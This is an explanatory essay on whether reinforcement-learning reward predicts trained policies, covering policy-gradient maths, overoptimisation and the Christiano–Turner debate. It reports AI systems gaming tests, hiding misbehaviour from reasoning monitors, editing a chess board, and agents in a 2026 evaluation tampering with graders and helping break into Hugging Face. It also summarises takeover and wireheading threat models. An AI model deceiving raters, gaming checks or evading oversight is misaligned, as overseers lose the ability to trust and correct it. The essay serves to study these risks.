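# Does optimisation pressure explain which policies reinforcement-learning agents end up with?

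## How reward changes a policy, and what optimisation pressure means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries things out, receives a number called the reward for each try, and changes so that it tends to receive higher rewards later. Researchers long used the method mainly for games and robot control, but since ChatGPT it has also become a standard late stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Because the procedure pushes behaviour towards reward, people often infer that the finished agent will have found whatever scores best, or that it will want to score well. How far such inferences hold is in dispute, especially in AI safety, where researchers need to predict what a trained system will do in situations that its training did not include. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due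 to the phrase "optimised for reward", which people use for at least four different claims.

### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a company trains a language model to write programs. For each problem, the model writes a program, and a script runs it against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the problem, an action is a whole program, and the rule is a neural network with many adjustable parameters.

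In other tasks an agent may act many times before the end. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the standard terms. A trajectory is one path through the task, and its return is the sum of the rewards along that path, with later rewards usually discounted, or counted for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over everything that could happen by chance. The usual setup for language models is simpler. As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one prompt and one response make up a whole episode, and nothing is discounted. The return is then a single reward, and the coding agent's expected reward is the probability that its program passes.

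The agent samples its programs, meaning it draws each one at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it can write different programs for the same problem. Training depends on this variety because the script can only score programs that the agent has written. Trying actions that the current policy does not favour is called *exploration*.

### The policy-gradient update

A *policy gradient* algorithm turns rewards into changes of the network's parameters. For a single action in response to a prompt, the direction of change is

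$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward, $s$ for the prompt, $a$ for the action and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of that action under the current policy. $A$ is the *advantage*: how much better the action did than the policy's average on that prompt. In words, the algorithm draws some programs from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and programs with a negative advantage less probable. The bigger the advantage, the bigger the shift. Reward enters this procedure as a multiplier on an update. The network need not receive it as an input or contain any representation of it.

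The mechanics are easiest to see with only a few possible actions, each with its own adjustable score, or logit. A softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For this case Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the change in the logit of action $i$ exactly:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

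Here $p_i$ is the action's current probability, $r_i$ its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward under the current policy, and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small constant that sets the step size. So the update depends on both how good the action is and how often the agent already takes it.

Suppose the coding agent either leaves the program unfinished and fails, attempts the problem honestly and passes 80% of the time, or hard-codes the outputs the tests require and always passes. Hard-coding is a case of *specification gaming*, which means earning reward through an unintended solution. The rewards of 0.8 for an honest attempt and 1 for hard-coding come from a toy model by the research group Geodesic. The starting probabilities are illustrative, and they give an average reward of 0.25.

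| What the agent does | Probability | Average reward | Advantage | Change in logit (before multiplying by η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished program | 0.70 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.175 |
| Honest attempt | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.55 | +0.138 |
| Hard-coded outputs | 0.05 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.038 |

Hard-coding earns the most, but the logit for honest attempts rises almost four times as fast because the agent makes five times as many of them. Later, once the unfinished programs have disappeared and 95% of the agent's programs are honest attempts, the average reward is 0.81. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than that, so each further step moves probability towards hard-coding, slowly at first. The same thing happens in Geodesic's simulations. When the exploiting solution starts out rare, the policy learns the faithful one first, then switches to the exploiting one if training goes on long enough.

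That update is exact, meaning that every action contributes at every step, and Mei and colleagues prove that it makes the policy converge on the best action. Actual training uses samples. If the algorithm draws 16 programs for a problem and hard-coding has a probability of 5%, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 contains it, in which case its logit does not change. At a probability of one in a thousand, the chance is 98%. A large network also differs from a table of separate logits because its responses to different problems share parameters, so an update on one problem alters behaviour on others. Geodesic states that its toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

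Developers train language models with more elaborate versions of this update. The most common ones belong to the policy gradient family, according to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits the size of each change. Once the probability of a well-rewarded response has risen by more than a set percentage since the agent sampled it, the gradient for that response drops to zero. Lambert notes that within those limits, PPO is roughly the ordinary policy gradient. It usually estimates the average reward with a second network, the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes as a variant of PPO, drops the critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

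In older reinforcement learning, an agent for a simple control task typically begins with random parameters, so its first actions are noise. A language model begins with a *starting policy* already shaped by pretraining on text and usually by some fine-tuning on examples. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes running reinforcement learning separately from two fine-tuned checkpoints (saved states of the model), using a variation of GRPO and rewards that a program could verify. In such a run, the probabilities $p_i$ are already far from uniform at the first step, and they multiply every advantage from then on.

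### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an agent "optimised for reward" may mean any of these:

1. The policy is *reward-optimal*: no policy earns a higher expected reward in that training environment.
2. Training tends to raise reward.
3. Training produced this policy because it earns more.
4. The policy aims at reward: the agent chooses actions because it expects them to score well.

Each can be true while the next is false.

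Whether a policy is reward-optimal doesn't depend on how it was produced. If the tests are so easy that the language model passes all of them before any reinforcement learning, its policy is reward-optimal from the start. Every advantage is then zero, so training never updates the policy. In the more familiar case, training raises reward but stops well short of the maximum. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean a search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward, without assuming that it reaches even a local optimum.

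A rising reward also doesn't explain everything about the final policy. Suppose the agent's pass rate climbs from 25% to 80%, and the finished agent gives its variables long descriptive names. If the names don't affect the tests and the agent already wrote them before reinforcement learning began, the reward doesn't explain the habit. In some real runs, much more than style was already in place before reinforcement learning. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has AI agents prepare a model checkpoint, which then goes through a shared stage of reinforcement learning. That stage consisted of between 88 and 273 small updates in five hours and mostly taught the models the answer format, so the final score largely reflected the checkpoint.

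Reward does explain some habits. Suppose an agent checks for empty inputs, programs with the check pass more tests, and the updates therefore strengthen the habit. This is *selection by training*. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the term to any computation in the model that gains influence over its actions, and treats reinforcement learning as a process that selects computations by the behaviour they cause. This explanation doesn't require the agent to represent the tests at all. It may check for empty inputs out of routine, or because the program would otherwise crash. A different agent might write the same check because it expects the tests to include an empty input, and nobody could tell the two agents apart by the programs they write for the training problems. If both are given permission to edit the test file, they may well behave differently.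 A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the general point that very similar behaviour in training can correspond to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

Even an agent that aims at reward may not have a reward-optimal policy. For example, it might try to guess what the tests contain and guess badly.

### Measuring the pressure

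*Optimisation pressure* is the tendency of a training process to move a policy towards higher reward. Its strength depends on the algorithm, the data and the length of training, and has no agreed unit.

The crudest measure of optimisation pressure is the number of updates. In Geodesic's toy model, more updates move the policy from the faithful solution to the exploiting one, with rewards and starting point unchanged. The count is less informative across different runs, because it leaves out how large each update was. If all the sampled programs for a problem pass, or all fail, the advantages are zero and the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. The count also leaves out where the run began. In *Singularity-Bench*, models that went through about 200 to 250 updates reached only 0.09 to 0.11 on a set of competition mathematics problems, while another run, from a different checkpoint,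 reached 0.286 after 97 updates.

*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over responses $y$ from the trained policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response is now than under the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. If the coding agent moves from the probabilities in the table to 10% unfinished programs, 85% honest attempts and 5% hard-coding, the distance is 0.85 nats. If it instead ends with 85% hard-coding and 5% honest attempts, the distance is larger, at 2.13 nats, because hard-coding was so rare at the start.

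Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far training moves a policy from its start. They subtract $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward, so a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to where it began. Lambert calls the allowed movement a "KL budget", though he adds that many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the policy that does best under this penalty, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If each row of the table is treated as a single action with the reward shown, $\beta = 0.25$ gives 7% unfinished programs, 64% honest attempts and 29% hard-coding, while $\beta = 0.05$ gives about 8% honest attempts and 92% hard-coding. The rewards and the starting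 policy are the same in both cases, so the change in the most common behaviour is due entirely to the strength of the pressure.

KL divergence works less well for comparing one method with another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a learned reward model, using PPO in some experiments and best-of-n sampling in others. KL gave clean trends within each method but was not comparable between them, since reinforcement learning used far more KL to get a similar effect. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

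Best-of-n sampling itself applies pressure without any training. The model draws $n$ responses, a scorer ranks them, and only the best survives. The coding agent might write 16 programs for each problem and submit one that passes. The number $n$ then serves as a dial for the pressure, and the usual formula converts it into KL divergence from the original policy:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this comes to about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with $n$, so Gao and colleagues had to go from 1,000 samples to 60,000 to get from about 6 nats to about 10.

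Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large $n$ is, best-of-n can at most return the good output every time, and that policy is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the original. The coding agent, with its pass-or-fail reward, is a similar case. If half its programs pass, and the scorer picks at random among those that do, best-of-16 moves it about 0.69 nats, well under half of what the formula gives. The formula is nearly exact when no two responses have the same score and every response is improbable. The error is then at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely response, or 480 times that probability when $n = 16$.

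People who accept all of these mechanics still draw different conclusions from them. Some think pressure towards reward is a strong guide to the trained policy, because they expect a higher-scoring policy to win out unless something specific prevents it. Others think reward shapes a policy step by step, by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, and that this gives no general reason to expect reward itself to become the policy's goal. A third group thinks the trained policy depends on both selection and the model's starting tendencies, so anyone forecasting it has to weigh both how much reward a behaviour earns and how likely the model was to produce it initially.

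## The view that pressure towards reward predicts the trained policy

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, published an essay arguing that training on reward gives no general reason to expect an agent that pursues reward. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, replied at length. He accepted several of Turner's caveats but still thought that if you know which policy earns more reward, you can predict a good deal about which policy training will produce.

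### Christiano's argument

The policy-gradient update is a form of gradient descent, which trains a network in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. Here a lower loss roughly means a higher expected reward. Christiano argues that if model A gets a lower loss than model B, that is a strong first reason to expect training to produce A. Something may prevent training from reaching A, but anyone who expects B should be able to say what it is.

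He then compares an agent that tries to complete the task with one that picks whatever actions it expects to lead to reward. He argues that, in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, the second approach will tend to earn more reward, so gradient descent will tend to favour it over time. He adds that one can make the same argument about small fragments of a policy instead of whole policies.

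Suppose that 5% of the coding agent's problems come with a faulty test that demands a wrong output. An agent that always writes what it believes to be a correct program might pass 80% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, for an expected reward of 0.76. An agent that writes whatever it expects the tests to accept, and passes 80% of both kinds, gets 0.80. If these two strategies were the only actions in the update rule from the previous section, each step would raise the test-guessing strategy's logit relative to the other's by 0.02η when both are equally common, and by about 0.0008η when test-guessing makes up 1% of attempts. This pressure is weak, but it always favours test-guessing. A real network doesn't choose between two finished agents, so the calculation shows only the direction of the pressure.

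An obvious objection is that gradient descent works locally. If the agent never thinks about reward, there is no such thinking for an update to strengthen. Christiano answers with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. Statistical associations between words already go some way towards that, so by the same logic one should be surprised that GPT-3 ever came to think about what words mean. (Turner's answer was that pretraining gives exact gradients towards the desired output, and reinforcement learning does not.)

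Another objection is that the agent might never try anything that reveals the difference between reward and the task. Christiano thinks the agent can find this difference without special exploration, because reward and the task differ even during the intended behaviour unless developers take extraordinary care to make the reward perfect. Faulty tests, for example, turn up in ordinary training, and if some of the agent's programs happen to give the output those tests demand, the update favours whatever produced those programs. This argument works well for departures from the intended behaviour that are close to what the agent already does, but less well for something like editing the file that stores the reward, which an agent may never do by accident. Predicting that also requires assuming that a habit of anticipating the tests, learned on small faults, carries over to much larger opportunities.

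The premise that reward is imperfect is hard to escape, at least in principle. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is constant. For any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, but the theorem doesn't show that training will produce that change. They also show that non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies.

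Christiano concedes that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, that trained policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, and that his argument is not a theorem. He also agrees that humans are poor at maximising their genetic fitness, although evolution selected them for it. But he notes that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expects that more selection would strengthen it. He objects that we can't infer from "gradient descent is imperfect" in which direction trained policies will deviate from optimal ones.

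### Cotra's version: playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) applies similar reasoning to a much more capable system. In its scenario, an imaginary company called Magma uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training scales far enough to produce a model that can automate frontier science, and that companies take only the obvious safety measures. She says she adopts the first and third assumptions as a starting point for analysis and doesn't necessarily believe them.

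Cotra infers from the second assumption that Alex can make creative plans and understands its own training, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Those people make mistakes, and a model that knows what their mistakes are can score higher by telling them what they want to hear. She suggests, for example, that if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, Alex would have received more reward by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training therefore pushes such a model towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the raters and knowingly disregarding their intent when the two conflict.

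Cotra argues that better raters and adversarial tests change which behaviour scores best, but that Alex still learns whichever behaviour does. Honesty can at best score as well as playing the game, and only if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could see that deceit would score higher. Some people have suggested to her that honesty might win anyway because it is simpler or more natural for a network to learn. Cotra thinks this is a fragile assumption, because it requires deep learning to be strong enough to produce a world-changing model, yet weak enough to settle on good behaviour when an obvious alternative reliably scores higher.

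The word "reliably" matters because a lie that a rater catches may earn less reward than the truth. The advantage of deception therefore depends on how often chances to deceive come up and how well the model recognises them. Cotra's assumptions about Alex's abilities make that advantage large.

She is less sure what Alex would want. It might value reward, or it might have what she calls a complex alien psychology with many motives. Even an Alex that wanted to help humanity would have to act in the lab as if it were maximising reward, or training would keep pushing it to change. Her forecast of Alex's behaviour during training therefore depends on optimisation pressure. Her forecast that Alex would try to seize control after deployment also depends on the claim that control would serve nearly any motive Alex might have. She says she isn't confident even in the overall conclusion.

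### An agent that already plans for reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent rather than a training process. The agent works out its goal from its observations, which include rewards. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever some state of the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that its goal is that state of the world, or that its goal is the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second idea, because the agent receives the reward exactly when it is sent. An agent that takes this idea seriously has an incentive to gain control of the sending, which researchers call wireheading.

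For the coding agent, the rival hypotheses would be that success means either writing a working program or getting a 1 in the log. Both fit every training episode in which nobody tampers with the log.

The result requires an agent that forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from, at least as well as a human does, and that acts on what it learns to get more reward. The agent must also start without a strong bias towards the intended reading, since it couldn't learn one from observation. With further assumptions about what such an agent could achieve, Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced one would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

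Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans for reward, which is the kind Christiano expects training to favour. Their argument gives a reason to expect such an agent to interfere with the reward, but it provides no independent evidence that training produces such agents.

### Selection on behaviour alone

One can also leave the agent's thoughts out altogether. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and either completes its task or observes a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. An assistant might have to send a document or withhold it, for example. They make three assumptions:

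1. Situations, and which action earns reward in them, vary independently from one generation to the next with fixed probabilities, and the copies' actions don't affect this.
2. The same action earns reward for every copy in a generation. Each copy that took it leaves $m$ copies, and the others leave none.
3. The population is so large that the share of copies taking each action is exact.

Let $p$ be the probability that the environment rewards the task action in some situation, and $f$ the share of copies that take it. The population then grows by a factor of $mf$ in some generations and $m(1-f)$ in others, so its long-run growth rate is

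$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when $f = p$. This is the paper's main proposition, that selection favours a population that takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. If the task earns reward 80% of the time, the fastest-growing population sends 80% of its copies to the task. Each copy then earns reward in 68% of generations on average, whereas a copy that always did the task would earn it in 80%. But if every copy always did the task, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct. Smaller departures from $f = p$ also slow growth. A population with $f = 0.9$ loses about 0.044 nats of growth per generation, and after 100 generations it is about 1% of the size it would have reached with $f = 0.8$.

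This complicates the simple picture, because selection here favours a policy with a lower expected reward per copy. It does so because the copies share the risk, as the second assumption states. If each copy faced an independent draw, always doing the task would be best. If the draw were shared only half the time, the best share of copies doing the task would be 0.88.

Their second proposition concerns a sandbox in which an automated scorer rewards only task completion. There $p = 1$, any shift towards the task speeds up growth, and the best policy is to do the task every time. This holds whatever objectives the agent started with, because selection acts only on behaviour. The proposition is probably the clearest statement of what pressure can predict without any psychology, but it leaves the agent's motives entirely open.

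Policy-gradient training updates one network instead of breeding a population. Brennan and colleagues found that small networks trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, approached always taking whichever action earned reward more often, rather than matching how often they chose each action to how often it was rewarded. Of the networks they tried, only one that learned to predict the rewarded action, and kept training on its whole history, came close to matching. For policy gradients, then, the usual forecast that the trained policy will maximise expected reward per attempt was more accurate than a forecast of matching.

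The researchers then moved the trained networks into the sandbox and examined situations where the earlier environment had never rewarded the task. A REINFORCE network that trained only on new observations took the task action every time after 10 exposures per situation. One that also replayed its old observations kept choosing conduct every time. Its record held about 139 earlier exposures per situation and 21 from the sandbox, so most of the rewards it trained on still favoured conduct. A forecast based on pressure therefore has to consider the data the algorithm uses, which may differ a lot from the agent's current environment. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that language models behave like these small networks, and their model excludes agents that tamper with the grader.

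### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Reasoning from pressure has its best record on the coarser question of what happens to the outcome developers wanted when training pushes harder on an imperfect measure of it. For the coding agent in the previous section, moderate pressure raises the real success rate, while strong pressure lowers it below its starting level. If hard-coded programs never really solve the problem, the agent starts with an average reward of 0.25 and truly solves 20% of problems. Under the tighter of the two KL penalties (β = 0.25), it earns 0.80 and solves 51%. Under the looser one (β = 0.05), it earns 0.98 but solves about 7%.

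*Overoptimisation* is the usual name for the second stage, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues measured it in their experiments with learned reward models. Because human ratings are expensive and noisy, a "gold" reward model stood in for the raters: it supplied the labels for training the proxies and later scored the optimised language models. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

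$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point ends up no better than it began.

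The effect doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on human comparisons of responses, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same rise and fall, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. The formula above had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the logarithm may not matter much. Models exploited response length, among other features, but correcting for it in the training objective didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

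In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how often more pressure towards a proxy reward lowers the true reward in settings other than language. They used small artificial decision problems: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, random problems with up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to get proxies at various distances from it. They then computed the best policy for each proxy while increasing the pressure, which they did by gradually weakening a term that kept the policy random. In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped as the pressure increased.

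They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards higher proxy reward from inside the solid also raises the true reward at first. Eventually the path hits a face and turns along it. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward, as may each later turn.

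The 19.3% figure depends on the sampled rewards, and developers don't pick rewards at random. More importantly, the calculation finds the best policy at each level of pressure directly, so it shows what happens to the true goal if optimisation succeeds. Gao and colleagues trained real language models and saw the decline, which is better evidence on whether actual training gets far enough for it to appear.

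### Specification gaming in frontier models

Outside these controlled set-ups, recent models also find unintended ways to score. Two of the experiments that Brennan and colleagues cite fit the view well. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models that couldn't beat a chess engine in the normal way sometimes edited the board. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough optimisation, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Someone who asked only which policy would score best could have predicted this, because a model that concealed its plan could avoid the penalty and still benefit from the misbehaviour.

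In the largest case, an evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave each of roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents turned a shared package registry into a message board, and about 700 of them later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that in much of this activity the agents were trying to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system. Cotra, one of the investigators, reported that the agents had developed a "universal cheat".

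Joining the intrusion is not the same as gaming the grader, so the 700 of 1,200 agents that joined don't represent a 58% rate of specification gaming. Their choices also weren't independent, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. For between 30 and 40 percent of the targets, the intended route was closed, which left those agents little way to score except by an unintended one. The investigators also recorded refusals, restraint, and help that brought the helper no benefit. Brennan and colleagues point out that none of this establishes how the agents acquired the behaviour, and that whether they wanted the score itself is a further question.

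## The view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

The Turner essay that Christiano was answering is about the goals of trained agents. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. A coding agent of this kind would prefer a logged reward of 1 with no working program to a working program with a logged reward of 0. Turner argued that policy-gradient training doesn't, in general, produce agents like this. He thought many researchers expected it to because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward, and that they had mistaken this description of the method for a fact about the agent.

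### The trash-collecting robot

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of trash in the can. Each press updates the robot's network. The network was probably processing the room around the robot while it tidied up, so the update strengthens *cognitive patterns*. These are computations that influence the robot's actions in some contexts, such as "if there is trash in front of the camera, grab it". Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes people think of something pleasant that the robot would naturally want.

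Suppose the robot later learns that the button triggers updates. It could press the button, and the update would make it more likely to press again. But past updates never strengthened a habit of choosing actions for the sake of updates, so Turner sees no reason why this knowledge would lead the robot to press it. If the robot cares about clearing trash, it has a reason not to press, because becoming a button-presser would lead it to clear less trash. He thinks most goals would provide a reason of this kind, and that people usually avoid addictive experiences on similar grounds. Quintin Pope, a researcher whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out that the robot might still want control of the button to protect its current goal from unwanted updates, which could be just as dangerous.

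Turner allows that agents can come to care about reward. When someone eats pizza because they are hungry and their friends are there, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led them to eat. If they were also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward strengthens that thought too, and over time they act for the sake of reward more often. He accepts that some people are like this, and he expected advanced agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside stronger desires for other things. He claims that reward-directed thinking grows most easily where it already influences decisions.

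One objection is that expected reward could influence an agent's decisions from the beginning of training. In 2022 Turner responded by asking why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't likewise start out thinking that putting trash away will lead to a blue wall, and end up caring about blue walls. The comparison isn't quite fair. The wall stays blue whatever the robot does, while the reward depends on its actions, so a network may gain something from predicting the reward but gains nothing from predicting the wall. Turner came close to this point when he considered training on many different tasks. All of the tasks might then strengthen reward-directed thinking, while each task-specific habit would be strengthened only by its own task.

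The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Turner revised this within months because updates can also create new computations. An image classifier, for example, starts with random weights. He kept the idea that updates build more easily on computations the network already has. An agent that already runs from wolves can readily learn to run from large furry animals after a frightening encounter with a bear. A network with no thoughts about reward could in principle develop them, but only if some series of updates produces them.

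The story also depends on credit assignment, the step that determines which computations an update strengthens. In its simplest form, a policy gradient is much cruder than Turner's pizza example suggests, because it doesn't identify which thoughts were responsible for the reward. If a program passes its tests, the update makes the whole response more probable, including any pointless remarks in it. The effect on those remarks cancels out only over many samples, because they appear about as often in responses that do worse than average. The updates reliably strengthen the parts that make passing more likely, which could include thoughts about the tests as well as thoughts about the program.

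Turner also concludes that developers should ask which cognitive patterns a given reward schedule will build, instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise. He thinks of the reward function as a schedule for building those patterns, whereas people often treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is and then worry about what would happen if an agent maximised it. Reward shaping already fits his description, because developers give extra reward for intermediate steps that nobody values for their own sake.

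His view allows for idealised agents that are designed to plan for reward, like the one Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analysed. He grants that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect reward-maximiser, would take over its own reward. But as far as he knows, no real training method produces agents that approach AIXI as they improve.

### Whether a model "gets" reward

Sam Ringer restates part of this argument in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. People often compare reinforcement learning to training a dog that likes biscuits and learns to sit because sitting brings them. Ringer thinks this comparison is wrong for the standard algorithms, because the scoring happens outside the model and each episode begins with no memory of the last. He instead compares them to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest, which eventually produces dogs that sit on command even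 though no dog ever got a biscuit.

This changes the usual story about deception, in which people can be fooled into giving reward, models want reward, and so models learn to fool people. Ringer replaces it with two possibilities. Raters may approve of behaviour they would have rejected had they known more, and the updates strengthen that behaviour whatever the model wants. Or training may produce a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the ratings, and the model might deceive people to reach that goal. He used to think Cotra's "playing the training game" was certain to happen, but now thinks it could happen only after training has somehow given the model goals.

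Ringer goes too far when he adds that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward", since the model never sees the reward. People want things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after their death. A language model can work out from its training text what a rater would approve of, and a coding agent that is allowed to run tests can see something very close to its reward before it finishes. A commenter on the post also notes that developers could feed the reward to the model directly, although the common methods don't. Part of Ringer's point is still useful, because the algorithm works without the agent ever experiencing a reward. Anyone who argues that the agent wants reward therefore has to explain how it came to represent reward and care about it.

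### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Christiano called model A's lower loss a "mechanistic" explanation of why gradient descent would learn A rather than B. Turner replied that a mechanistic explanation describes the causal chain by which something happens, whereas Christiano had given a reason, possibly a good one, why it should happen.

The coding agent from the first section shows that each kind of explanation can succeed where the other fails. Christiano's reasoning predicts from the start that the agent will hard-code, because hard-coding earns the most reward. If training stops while 95% of the programs are still honest attempts, this forecast is wrong, and the causal chain explains why, since honest attempts were more common at the start. Suppose instead that a hundred longer runs with different random samples all end in hard-coding. Separate histories of each run's lucky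 and unlucky batches would leave out what the runs have in common, which is that hard-coding earned more throughout.

An explanation like Christiano's therefore needs evidence that training reaches A by many routes, but it needn't trace any particular one. The evidence must show that small steps towards A also earn more reward, that the agent's samples reveal the difference, and that training lasts long enough. An explanation like Turner's must identify what the agent sampled and which computations produced it, and nobody can do this in full for a large network. His own account of the robot is a guess at such a chain of events. He admits he isn't certain it is legitimate to describe updates in English at all, since the changes inside a network may not correspond to human concepts. Requiring a mechanism is therefore a reason to doubt confident explanations on both sides.

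The two explanations overlap at the level of a single update. Each update depends on differences in reward among the responses the agent actually gave, so these differences help cause the resulting policy, but a difference between A and B that never appears in any sample does not. It therefore matters that Christiano's argument also applies to small fragments of a policy. Even if A is far from the current policy, the reward difference can act on a small piece of A that already earns more.

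Turner argues that what a network learns won't be about reward. Suppose updates strengthen an agent's moves to the right when the exit of a maze is on the right, but not when a wall is there. To learn this pattern, the network has to distinguish exits from walls, so Turner expects it to learn features of the maze. He sees no similar need for it to represent the place in the computer's memory where the reward is stored.

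That seems right as long as the reward always goes to reaching the exit. The coding agent with faulty tests is different. Guessing the tests earns more reward than writing correct programs only where a test is faulty, and to collect that extra reward the network needs a feature that goes beyond correctness, something like "what this test will accept". Such a feature is closer to the reward than a feature of the program is, but it is still far from the stored number itself. Imperfect rewards therefore give Christiano part of what he needs, but more would be required for the network to care about the number for its own sake.

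### The argument from evolution

Turner's most general objection is that inferring goals from selection would also justify false conclusions. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, directly or through relatives, and biologists call success at this *inclusive genetic fitness*. Humans are a product of that process, yet they don't make fitness their goal. So "the process selected for X" doesn't imply "the product aims at X", and anyone who infers reward-seeking from training on reward needs a further reason.

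The counterexample makes Christiano's forecast less certain but doesn't refute it, because he had offered lower loss only as a strong first reason. His reply, that people do want fit grandchildren and would want them more under further selection, is harder to assess. The wish for grandchildren is much closer to fitness than hunger is, which suggests that selection can push desires towards its own criterion. But it isn't a wish for copies of one's genes. A man who wanted those above all would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, and few men do. Nobody has observed human selection for long enough to see whether people would eventually come to want fitness itself.

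*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* offers a more optimistic reading, pointing out that human intelligence enormously increased fitness by evolution's own measure. This is compatible with Turner's claim, because a species can do very well on a measure that hardly any of its members think about. An agent could likewise earn a great deal of reward without thinking about reward.

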